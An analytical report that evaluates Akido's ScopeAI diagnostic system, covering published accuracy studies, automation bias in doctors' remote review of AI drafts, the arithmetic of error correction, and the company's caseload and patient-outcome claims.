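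Doctronic's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 405 of the 500 visits, or 81%. At least one of its first four matched in 477, or 95.4%. A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which the first diagnoses had seemed to differ. In 36 of them, the two diagnoses were equivalent, which would raise agreement on the first diagnosis to about 88%. Of the remaining 61, the reviewer preferred the AI's note in 35 and the clinician's in 9, and could not decide in 17.

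These are good results, but the design favoured agreement. The clinicians received the AI's note before they met the patient, so some may have adopted its diagnosis. GPT-4, another language model, judged whether the diagnoses matched. The physician who reviewed the disagreements could recognise the AI's notes by their consistent style. Most of the researchers worked for Doctronic. The study measured agreement with a clinician, and nobody followed the patients to find out what they actually had.

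The patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. The researchers found no case in which the AI had invented a diagnosis or treatment that the conversation did not support. They calculated that, with 500 visits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. Detecting rare but dangerous errors would take a much larger study.

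Hayat and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of an AI system from the company K Health at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. The study covered 461 adult visits for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The AI's recommendations agreed with the clinicians' in 56.8% of cases, while Doctronic's treatment plans were "compatible" with the clinicians' in 99.2%. Much of that difference probably reflects how strictly each team defined agreement. Experts rated K Health's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%, so an AI that disagrees with a doctor is not always wrong.

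Some of the strongest evidence that language models can diagnose well comes from a study published in *Science* on 30 April 2026 by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital. In one part, which covered fewer than 80 patients, the AI diagnosed real emergency patients from their electronic records, using only the information doctors had at the time. It outperformed two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model's diagnosis was exact or very close in about two-thirds of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians.

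*A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the model was OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI released it in 2024, and today's models are much more capable. The comparison with ScopeAI is limited because the AI in the study never spoke to a patient. Hospital staff had asked the questions, taken the measurements and written the notes. Other parts of the study used written cases, some of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

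The researchers concluded that medical AI was ready for prospective clinical trials, which follow patients from treatment onward, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026). They did not conclude that it could replace doctors. Adam Rodman, a co-author, said he felt "a little bit queasy" about how others might use the results, according to SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*.

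Microsoft has tested an AI system on a task closer to how ScopeAI chooses its questions. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes how the company turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The AI or a physician starts with a little information and must ask questions and order tests to get more. In Microsoft's 2025 results, its system reached the right diagnosis in 80% to 85.5% of cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%, according to the data company Scale AI. The physicians could not look anything up, which is a severe handicap when diagnosing rare diseases that most doctors never encounter. *Science* published Microsoft's work on the system in October 2026.

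These exercises are encouraging for a product like ScopeAI because they test whether an AI can work towards a diagnosis rather than recognise one in a finished summary. But every case had an interesting diagnosis, and a primary care clinic mostly sees people with minor or familiar illnesses. A system that excels at finding rare diseases might order too many tests for patients with ordinary headaches, and this benchmark includes no such patients.

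Results from simulated conversations have been worse. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in 7,097 text consultations with 366 simulated patients. Another language model played each patient, working from an invented medical record, and could withhold information depending on the patient's mood. A panel of AI judges scored each conversation from 1 to 4 on up to 105 criteria. All nine models did poorly on a variety of measures, including differential diagnosis, which the researchers emphasized.

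Even GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the test, scored only 60% to 70% in core medical competence and in patient safety. These scores correspond to about 3 on the four-point scale, not to the share of diagnoses it got right. Llama 3.3 scored substantially lower than the leading models in medical competence. It belongs to the model family that Akido had adapted for most of ScopeAI by 2025, but Akido's additional training may have closed much of the gap. The researchers gave each model only a basic instruction to act as a doctor, and all nine models are now more than a year old. The results therefore support the claim that interviewing is harder than answering exam questions more strongly than the claim that current products interview badly.

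Google's AMIE, a conversational system for diagnosis, did better in a trial with actors who played patients from written scenarios. Hayat and colleagues report that its diagnoses and management plans were about as accurate as practising physicians'. Actors can test whether an AI asks good questions, but they know their symptoms and describe them when asked.

| Test | Patients | Who gathered the history | Main result |
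|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, in Hayat and colleagues | 500 live visits | AI, by text | First diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% |
| K Health, in Hayat and colleagues | 461 live visits | AI, by structured chat, before a video visit | Experts rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal, and 67.1% of clinicians' |
| Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess | Records of real emergency patients, plus written cases | Hospital staff | AI outperformed two physicians on the emergency records |
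| Microsoft | 304 written cases | AI, from a case file | 80% to 85.5% correct |
| MedPI, by Fajardo and colleagues | 366 simulated patients | AI, by text | Weak differential diagnosis in all nine models |
| AMIE, in Hayat and colleagues | Actors | AI, by text | Similar to practising physicians |

These studies make it plausible that ScopeAI usually includes the right diagnosis on its list, especially for common complaints, but they give less support to a figure as high as 99%. Doctronic reached 95.4% with four guesses instead of three, on mostly routine illnesses, in a study whose design favoured agreement. Akido's patients include people with heart disease, lung disease and rheumatic conditions, as well as homeless people who have gone years without care. ScopeAI may be better than Doctronic's 2025 system, or its test may have been easier, but no one can tell which unless Akido publishes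 its method.

None of the published tests used ScopeAI's exact setup either. Doctronic's patients typed their own answers, whereas an Akido worker reads questions aloud and software transcribes the replies. A worker can notice confusion or rephrase a question, which may improve on a text chat, but can also hurry or miss a transcription error. A fair test would use ScopeAI's whole process with real patients and have a doctor who had not read its suggestions examine each patient separately.

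### The AI Clinical Advisory Council

Akido has set up a body that could ask for such a test, the AI Clinical Advisory Council, which it announced in July 2026. Healthcare Innovation described the council as an independent panel of clinicians, "health equity voices", insurance leaders and patient advocates, tasked with providing "external oversight" of Akido's AI systems and protocols. MedTech Spectrum instead described its task as supporting the development of Akido's AI-enabled model of care. Oversight and support can conflict, for example if the council thinks ScopeAI should not be used in a specialty that Akido wants to enter.

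Neither outlet named any council members. By early December 2026, Akido did not seem to have published a membership list, a charter or any findings by the council. It is unclear whether the members can see patient records and error reports, whether Akido pays them, and whether they can delay a launch or publish a criticism. The lack of findings is understandable because the council was only four months old by then, but Akido could have published the names on the first day.

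By comparison, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* names the physicians, researchers and other experts who advise the state on medical AI pilots, and lists their jobs. Members review proposals for clinical appropriateness, help set standards of evidence and propose safeguards. They have no veto, because the state office decides whether each pilot goes ahead. But a company that wants a pilot in Utah has to satisfy an office it doesn't control, while Akido chose to create its own council and, as far as outsiders can tell, can ignore its advice.

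## Does the doctor's review catch the AI's mistakes?

Akido argues that ScopeAI is safe because a doctor or other licensed clinician approves every diagnosis, test and prescription. This approval protects patients only if the clinician notices when ScopeAI is wrong. Akido does not appear to have published how often clinicians notice, so the best evidence comes from studies that tested doctors in similar situations. In some of these studies, researchers deliberately gave doctors incorrect AI advice.

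The main concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations more often than their quality warrants. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covering aviation, medicine and the military attributed this bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on AI advice. Busy people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, so its remaining mistakes can become harder to catch as it gets more reliable.

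In a 2025 MIT Technology Review article on ScopeAI, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that doctors might end up "nodding along" with the software. Akido replied that ScopeAI's design counters blind spots and that the company trains its doctors not to rely on the system too much.

Asynchronous review may make the problem worse, because the doctor starts by reading a finished argument rather than seeing the patient. If the note already contains a diagnosis of COPD and the reasons for it, the doctor has to work backwards from that diagnosis, using a transcript of answers to ScopeAI's own questions. If a breathless patient has swollen legs but ScopeAI never asked about them, the doctor will see nothing wrong in the transcript.

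Remote review has some advantages too. The doctor can reread the patient's exact words and doesn't face a patient in the room who hopes for antibiotics. Rereading should help the doctor catch mistakes that contradict the transcript, such as notes that list a drug allergy the patient never mentioned, but it helps much less with mistakes caused by missing information.

### The arithmetic of a second check

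Suppose that ScopeAI's plan is wrong in a share *e* of visits. The doctor corrects a share *c* of the wrong plans and spoils a share *h* of the good ones, for example by replacing a correct diagnosis with an incorrect one. The share of visits that end with a wrong plan is:

Final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

The first term covers mistakes the doctor misses, and the second covers mistakes the doctor introduces. For example, if e = 10%, c = 50% and h = 1%, ScopeAI gets 100 plans wrong in 1,000 visits. The doctor fixes 50 of them but makes 9 of the 900 correct plans wrong, so 59 patients, or 5.9%, end up with a wrong plan.

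The next table varies *c* and keeps *h* at 1%. All of its numbers are illustrations, not estimates for ScopeAI.

| Share of wrong plans the doctor corrects | Final error rate if the AI is wrong in 10% of visits | Final error rate if the AI is wrong in 2% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

If the AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of visits, and the doctor corrects a fraction *c* of those errors but wrongly changes a fraction *h* of the AI's correct answers, review lowers the error rate only when the mistakes fixed, *ec*, exceed the mistakes added, (1 − *e*)*h*. With *h* at 1%, the doctor must catch more than 9% of the AI's errors when the AI is wrong in 10% of visits, and more than 49% when it is wrong in 2%. A more accurate AI therefore needs a doctor who catches a larger share of its errors or less often overrules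 it when it is right.

Akido's accuracy figures can't be used as *e*, because a plan can be wrong even when ScopeAI lists the right diagnosis third. The formula also counts all errors equally. If a doctor catches one missed heart attack but introduces errors into two prescriptions for athlete's foot, the error rate rises even though the review probably saved a life.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

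Training doctors against over-reliance is sensible, but a trial in Pakistan suggests that it isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

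The doctors with flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases for doctors with flawed advice and 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors, so if all of the harm came from the other three, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those.

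Using the AI was optional in this trial, and about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. An Akido doctor has less choice, because the doctor's job is to approve the AI's draft. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It is also unclear whether the planted errors and a model's own errors are equally hard to spot.

A study of messages to patients comes closer to measuring *c*. In 2025 Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors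 failed to adequately address it.

That is a correction rate of 25% to 35%. With the other illustrative values unchanged (e = 10%, h = 1%), the final error rate would be 7.4% to 8.4%, so the review would lower the error rate by only about a quarter at best. As at Akido, a doctor checked a written draft without the patient present. But four errors are a very small sample, and doctors may well read a proposed diagnosis more carefully than a reply to a message.

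ScopeAI's reasons for each diagnosis may help doctors check it, but they could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of supporting evidence more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical literature. They judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer and could change their own.

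CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, leading them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. The 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong are worrying. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where one seemed to.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. Some questions may have been hard enough to mislead both the AI and a doctor who was already unsure. Still, the doctors in this study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage that Akido's doctors may lack. Akido could copy this by having doctors record a diagnosis from the transcript before they open ScopeAI's note, but that would use up some of the time the software saves.

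Doctors do not always defer to AI. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, and only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists could check the AI against the tissue on the slides. A remote Akido doctor has no such direct evidence, apart from any test results and measurements in the record.

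Some doctors make the opposite mistake and trust the AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average. The researchers' explanation was that radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. At Akido, this habit would raise *h*, because doctors would overrule good plans. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore improve one half of the formula and worsen the other.

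### Google's test of remote review

The closest published match to Akido's design is a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It tested a version of AMIE, the company's diagnostic chatbot, that could question patients but was instructed not to give them medical advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and typed their answers. AMIE then wrote a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

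An experienced primary care doctor reviewed the note beside the full transcript. The doctor could edit any part of the note, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers told these doctors to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, and didn't say whether an AI or a person had done the interview. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. Independent doctors then graded the notes before and after editing, using the known answer to each scenario.

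AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, as scored by an automated grader, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors. The supervising doctors' edits improved the rated quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Their edits to the early-career doctors' notes improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios.

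Some of this has innocent explanations. A strong note leaves less to improve, and the reviewers and graders may have disagreed about what a good note looks like. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. They also added warnings and more urgent follow-up, which the diagnostic scores did not measure. A lower rating does not always mean a worse result for the patient, so the 4 and the 13 can't be used as values for *c* and *h*. But the trial does not support the assumption that a doctor's edits make an AI's diagnosis better.

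Vedadi and colleagues found that the doctors could consistently correct one kind of mistake, false statements in the notes, presumably because they had the transcript to compare them with. In one scenario, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

No such comparison was possible for questions that AMIE had not asked. Each scenario had ten "red flag" symptoms that could point to something serious, and AMIE covered 64.2% of them. That was more than either human group covered, and no clinician is expected to ask about all ten. A doctor who notices that an important question is missing can ask for another consultation, but in interviews some reviewers complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient.

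Akido's arrangement may be better in this respect, because its facilitator can answer the doctor's questions about the interview and the doctor can arrange to see the patient. Google's reviewers were also new to the job, and the model behind AMIE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now far behind the best available. Other differences favour Google. The actors playing its patients knew their symptoms, and its reviewers had no patients waiting. Those reviewers spent about 60% as long on each case as doctors in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. Akido's doctors may catch fewer mistakes if they approve notes much faster than that, but Akido has not said how long they spend.

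### What a conversation adds

The Cedars-Sinai study of K Health's AI, in which experts rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors', helps show what a doctor gains by speaking to the patient. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used records of virtual visits in which patients answered the AI's questions and then saw a doctor by video. The AI asked an average of 25 questions in five minutes, according to Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025).

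In 67.9% of visits, the experts gave the AI and the doctor equal scores. They preferred the AI's recommendations in 20.8% and the doctor's in 11.3%, according to Epocrates. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, said that the AI was better at identifying critical warning signs but that doctors were better at "eliciting a more complete history from patients" and adapting their advice. With asynchronous review, the AI can still flag warning signs, but the doctor has much less opportunity to draw out a history and adapt the advice unless they call the patient.

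The study did not test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, though. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody knows how many did. HCPLive (2025) reported that the experts who graded the recommendations knew which came from the AI. K Health funded the work. The study also included only visits in which the AI was confident, according to *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health. Coughs and urinary infections are simpler than many of the problems that Akido's cardiologists and street teams see, so the AI's lead and the doctors' contribution could both be quite different at Akido.

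AI seems to help when a doctor stays in the conversation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI assistance listed the correct diagnosis among their first three in 105 of 140 consultations (75%), compared with 78 of 120 (65%) without it. This supports the version of ScopeAI that Akido emphasised in July 2026, in which a doctor uses it during the visit.

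It may matter less whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of both orders. *AI Consilium* says that each improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but that doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Average scores like these do not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

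### The patient without a shower

A medically correct plan can still fail. For example, one of Brett Feldman's homeless patients had scabies but no shower for the usual wash, so Feldman, a physician assistant (a clinician who can diagnose and prescribe), chose an oral drug with a second dose due a week later.

Feldman told CalMatters that AI could not work out the best way to get that second dose to the patient, and neither could a doctor who had not met the patient and seen how they lived, LAist reported. He also said that a homeless patient who has trouble with a drug may have no easy way to contact the doctor. He said of ScopeAI that "this would not work for this population".

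The missing shower is the easier half of the problem, because the community health workers on Feldman's team would probably know who can wash. KQED's *How Street Medicine Teams Are Tackling the Unhoused Health Care Crisis* describes them handing out hygiene supplies and helping people find housing.

The second dose is harder because it requires a judgement about a particular person. A worker who has known the patient for months may make that judgement better than a doctor who has met the patient once. But the worker has to know that the question matters, and someone without medical training may not realise that scabies treatment usually involves washing, or that this drug needs a repeat dose. If ScopeAI's questions cover only the rash, the worker may have no reason to mention that the patient moves camp every few days.

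One remedy would be to show the worker the proposed plan before the doctor approves it and ask whether the patient could follow it. Akido has not described such a step. It would use the worker's knowledge with little extra work, but workers can have automation bias too, and one with no clinical background may hesitate to contradict both the software and a doctor. Feldman is right that a remote doctor working from the transcript alone would probably miss problems like this. His argument is weaker if the doctor's team includes a worker who knows the patient well and has a clear way to object.

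### Why a low correction rate proves little

Akido monitors how often its doctors correct ScopeAI. This is useful for finding sudden changes, such as a jump in corrections after an update. On its own, though, it can't distinguish a good AI from inattentive doctors, because both lead to few corrections. In the terms used above, ignoring edits that fail to fix a wrong plan, the correction rate is:

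Correction rate = ec + (1 − e)h

Two imaginary clinics can have the same rate and very different results. In both, doctors spoil 1% of the good plans.

| Per 1,000 visits | Good AI, attentive doctors | Poor AI, inattentive doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans from the AI | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong plans the doctors fix | 18 | 19 |
| Good plans the doctors spoil | 10 | 9 |
| Plans the doctors change | 28 | 28 |
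| Patients left with a wrong plan | 12 | 90 |

A manager who knew only that doctors changed 28 plans at each clinic would think the two clinics were equally safe. A fall in the rate of changes is just as ambiguous, because ScopeAI may be improving or the doctors may be getting used to clicking "approve".

The same problem affects large studies of agreement between doctors and AI. In 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and one from its list 84.2%, according to the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. The review describes these figures as a measure of agreement rather than accuracy because the clinicians had access to the AI's output.

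Akido could measure the doctors' attention directly by mixing some altered notes in with the real ones and counting how many the doctors catch. Airport security systems do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Akido would have to block any orders based on the altered notes and make sure the real patients' correct notes were not delayed. If doctors caught about half of the planted errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way with 100 errors and about 5 with 400. The planted errors should resemble ScopeAI's real ones, including notes from interviews that left out an important question, or the test would mostly measure proofreading.

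Akido could measure the final result with blind second readings. A second doctor would diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing ScopeAI's draft or the first doctor's decision, and a third would judge any differences. Akido could then compare ScopeAI's draft, the approved plan and the independent opinion to see whether the review had helped or harmed, much as Google's graders did with notes before and after editing. The second doctor would need to speak to at least some of the patients, because someone reading only the same transcript could miss the same symptoms, such as swollen legs.

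## Do doctors treat more patients, and do the patients fare better?

The doctor shortage that Akido's plan is meant to address could be much smaller than the 86,000 mentioned in coverage of the plan. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) gives 86,000 as the top of a projected range for 2036 that starts at 13,500. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) published the estimate in March 2024 and still lists it as its most recent.

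The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) expects a larger gap. Its *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025) projects a shortage equivalent to 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038, or about one for every seven now practising. An earlier HRSA projection was 187,130 by 2037. The two estimates differ by a quarter for almost the same year, so these numbers are all best treated as rough estimates.

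HRSA also expects the shortage to be much worse outside metropolitan areas, where the supply of physicians would meet 42% of the need by 2038, compared with 95% within them, according to *The physician shortage by specialty* from Becker's Physician Leadership. Akido's three markets are mostly urban, so the national shortage is a weaker argument for its clinics than it would be for rural ones.

A citywide average can hide people who have no doctor, though. In a survey by the University of California, San Francisco, nearly a quarter of homeless Californians had gone without medical care they needed in the previous six months, LAist reported. Only 39% had a primary care provider. Akido's argument from scarcity is strongest for these patients, because many of them would otherwise go without care.

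### How many more patients can a doctor treat?

Akido and its executives have given several answers, which range from less than twice as many patients to five times as many.

| Date | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Doctors can see four to five times as many patients | MIT Technology Review |
| November 2025 | "Fourfold increase in daily patient capacity" | Web Summit (AI-generated summary) |
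| January 2026 | A street doctor's caseload rose from about 200 to about 350 | LAist |
| February 2026 | Street medicine providers see 2.5 to 3 times as many patients | Healthcare Innovation |

The January figure, an increase of 1.75 times, covers the street medicine doctors in Los Angeles and Kern counties. It came from Karthik Murali, who runs Akido's programmes for low-income patients. It is the most useful of the four figures because he gave the numbers before and after.

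These claims measure different things. A caseload is the number of people under a doctor's care at one time, whereas daily capacity is the number of visits a doctor can handle in a day. The two are linked by how often each patient is seen:

Visits per month = caseload × visits per patient per month

Akido's Matt Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that street medicine patients see their providers 2.2 times a month, more often than before. At that rate, a caseload of 350 would produce 770 visits a month. If the old caseload of 200 patients averaged 1.3 to 1.5 visits each a month, total visits would now be 2.5 to 3 times as high. That matches Siegler's other figure, although he was referring to patients rather than visits. Akido has not published the old visit rate, so this is only one way to reconcile the numbers.

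Assuming 21 working days a month, 770 monthly visits is about 37 a day. A doctor who walks between encampments could hardly manage that, but one who mostly reviews notes could. Nurse practitioners or other clinicians may also handle some of the visits.

If the higher claims are right, doctors have very little time for each patient. If an ordinary visit takes a doctor 20 minutes, including the notes, then seeing 1.75 times as many patients in the same working day would leave about 11 minutes for each, seeing four times as many would leave five, and seeing five times as many would leave four. In Google's trial of remote review, experienced doctors spent about 60% as long on each case as other doctors had spent on a full text consultation. That would allow about 1.7 times as many patients, which is close to Murali's figure. A fourfold increase would require much faster approvals, and hurried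 reviewers are more prone to automation bias.

### How much time comes from the notes?

Murali attributed the larger caseloads to doctors spending less time on routine questions and paperwork. An AI scribe can take over much of the paperwork, but the doctor still asks the questions, so trials of scribes give some idea of how much each time saving contributes.

Scribes save doctors a modest amount of time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. Doctors who received Nabla reduced the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while those who received Microsoft's product had no significant reduction. If a note takes five minutes, 9.5% is about 28 seconds, or less than ten minutes over a day of 20 visits. The doctors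 used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so a doctor who used one every time might save more. Even so, better note-taking alone seems unlikely to double a doctor's caseload.

Having AI question the patient seems to save more time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in China in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot. A specialist who spent all of the saved time on extra patients could see about 1.4 times as many. These were very short hospital consultations, and every patient still met the doctor. Akido could reasonably expect a larger gain when the doctor doesn't meet the patient, but most of that gain would come from the doctor's absence.

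### Who does the work instead?

ScopeAI moves much of the work of a visit from doctors to lower-paid staff, one of whom has to sit with the patient throughout a 45-minute consultation.

Treating more patients this way takes many assistants. If a doctor who used to see 20 patients a day now reviews 80, the interviews take 60 hours at 45 minutes each. An assistant who spent seven and a half hours a day on interviews could finish ten, so the doctor would need eight assistants. At the pay Akido advertised for facilitators in 2025, they would together earn between $366,000 and $416,000 a year. That is more than most American primary care doctors earn, but much less than the cost of the three extra doctors otherwise needed to see the other 60 patients. If all of Akido's 240 providers worked this way, the company would need about 1,900 assistants. ScopeAI would therefore reduce the need for doctors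 but create many jobs for assistants, at least until patients answered its questions without one.

ScopeAI would change the doctor's job as much as the assistant's. According to Akido Labs, the time saved lets providers concentrate on complex cases. Many doctors would welcome fewer routine visits and less typing. MedTech Spectrum reported that Samant said in the July announcement that doctors were leaving medicine because the system asks them "to do more with less every year". A Yale study found that the share of physicians leaving practice each year rose from 3.5% to 4.9% between 2013 and 2019, according to Becker's Physician Leadership. If ScopeAI persuaded some of them to stay, it would ease the shortage in a way that caseload figures don't measure. But a day of approving 80 notes, interrupted only by the hardest patients, could also be tiring. Akido has not published any figures on whether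 its doctors stay longer.

Outreach workers gain the most responsibility. LAist reported that Steve Good, who runs Five Keys, one of Akido's Bay Area partners, hopes they will have time to bond with patients, while a doctor would be rushing to the next one. Siegler told Healthcare Innovation that it is very hard for a doctor to go from tent to tent with pen and paper, and that most providers can't afford it. A worker who already knows the people in a camp can collect much of the information instead.

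This division of labour probably also explains Akido Labs' claim, in May 2025, that its AI-based visits had delivered "5x more face-to-face time with patients". Much of that extra time may be with the assistant. A 45-minute interview with an assistant is five times as long as a nine-minute conversation with a doctor, so Akido could reach its figure without the doctor spending any more time with patients. Patients may well prefer 45 minutes with a friendly assistant to nine with a hurried doctor, but they should know whether the figure refers to time with the assistant or the doctor.

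### What has Akido reported about its patients?

Akido has published its results in press releases and interviews, mostly about street medicine.

| Measure | Reported result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face time | Five times as much | May 2025, repeated July 2026 | Akido Labs; Pennic |
| Net Promoter Score | 96 | May 2025, repeated July 2026 | Akido Labs; Pennic |
| Start of addiction medication | Possible within four hours of first contact | January 2026 | Future Communities Institute |
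| Turnaround for urgent prescriptions, particularly for opioid addiction | About 24 hours | February 2026 | Healthcare Innovation |
| Patients who see a provider on the day they enrol | Two-thirds, or 65% | Early 2026 | Fierce Healthcare; Healthcare Innovation |
| Same-day access to care | 53% | July 2026 | Pennic |
| Patients who stay in care | 70% at six months | Early 2026 | Fierce Healthcare |
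| Emergency department visits | Down 40% "in some areas" | Early 2026 | Fierce Healthcare |
| Emergency department visits | Down 55% | July 2026 | Pennic |

The medication figures are the most encouraging. Murali told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of Akido's street medicine patients have a substance use disorder. Medicines such as buprenorphine and methadone substantially reduce deaths from opioid addiction, but someone who agrees to treatment may change their mind, move camp or overdose within days. Even without a trial of ScopeAI, it is therefore likely that getting these medicines to patients sooner saves lives.

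The two waiting times do not quite match. Future Communities Institute wrote in January that the programme "can initiate" treatment within four hours, which describes what is possible. Siegler's 24 hours, reported three weeks later, sounds more like a typical wait. Akido has not published the share of patients who start within either period or the share who are still taking the medicine months later, both of which would matter more than the fastest time.

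The figures also don't show whether access improved or worsened during 2026. If the 65% who saw a provider on the day they enrolled and the 53% with same-day access are the same measure, access fell, possibly because Akido enrolled people who were harder to reach. But "same-day access" may also include existing patients who ask for an appointment, in which case the two figures aren't comparable. Neither figure has a baseline from before ScopeAI.

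ScopeAI's contribution to the 70% retention rate can't be determined without a rate from the same teams before they used it, or from similar teams that don't use it. The rate sounds high for people who often lose their phones and have to move, but good outreach workers can keep patients in care without AI.

### The Net Promoter Score

A Net Promoter Score is based on customers' answers to one question, how likely they are to recommend the service on a scale from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors, and those who answer 7 or 8 are neither.

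Net Promoter Score = percentage of promoters − percentage of detractors

The score can run from −100 to 100, so 96 is close to perfect. Akido has not published how many patients it surveyed, how it chose them or how many declined to answer. It could have surveyed thousands, or only 25, with 24 answering 9 or 10 and the other answering 7 or 8. People who disliked a visit and never came back are less likely to fill in a survey.

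The figures may also be out of date. Akido published the score of 96 and the fivefold increase in face-to-face time in May 2025, and Pennic listed both again as results of ScopeAI in July 2026. It is more likely that Akido reused the old figures than that the score was still exactly 96 fourteen months later. If so, the figures describe an earlier version of the software and a smaller group of patients, which makes them weak support for a plan to use ScopeAI in 100 clinics.

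Satisfaction is also a poor guide to medical quality, because a patient can be happy with a long, kind interview that ends in the wrong diagnosis.

### Why a fall in emergency visits proves little

The fall in emergency visits would be Akido's most important result if ScopeAI caused it. Emergency care is expensive, and homeless people rely on it heavily. Fierce Healthcare reported that they accounted for a quarter of the San Francisco Fire Department's ambulance trips in the first ten months of 2023. Street medicine plausibly prevents some emergency visits, since a patient whose infected wound is cleaned in a tent may not need to go to hospital.

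Patients often join a health programme when they are unusually ill. Someone who went to the emergency department four times in the spring may go twice in the autumn without any help, because the spring was unusually bad. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A programme that enrols people at their worst and compares their visits before and after will usually appear to work, even if it has no effect.

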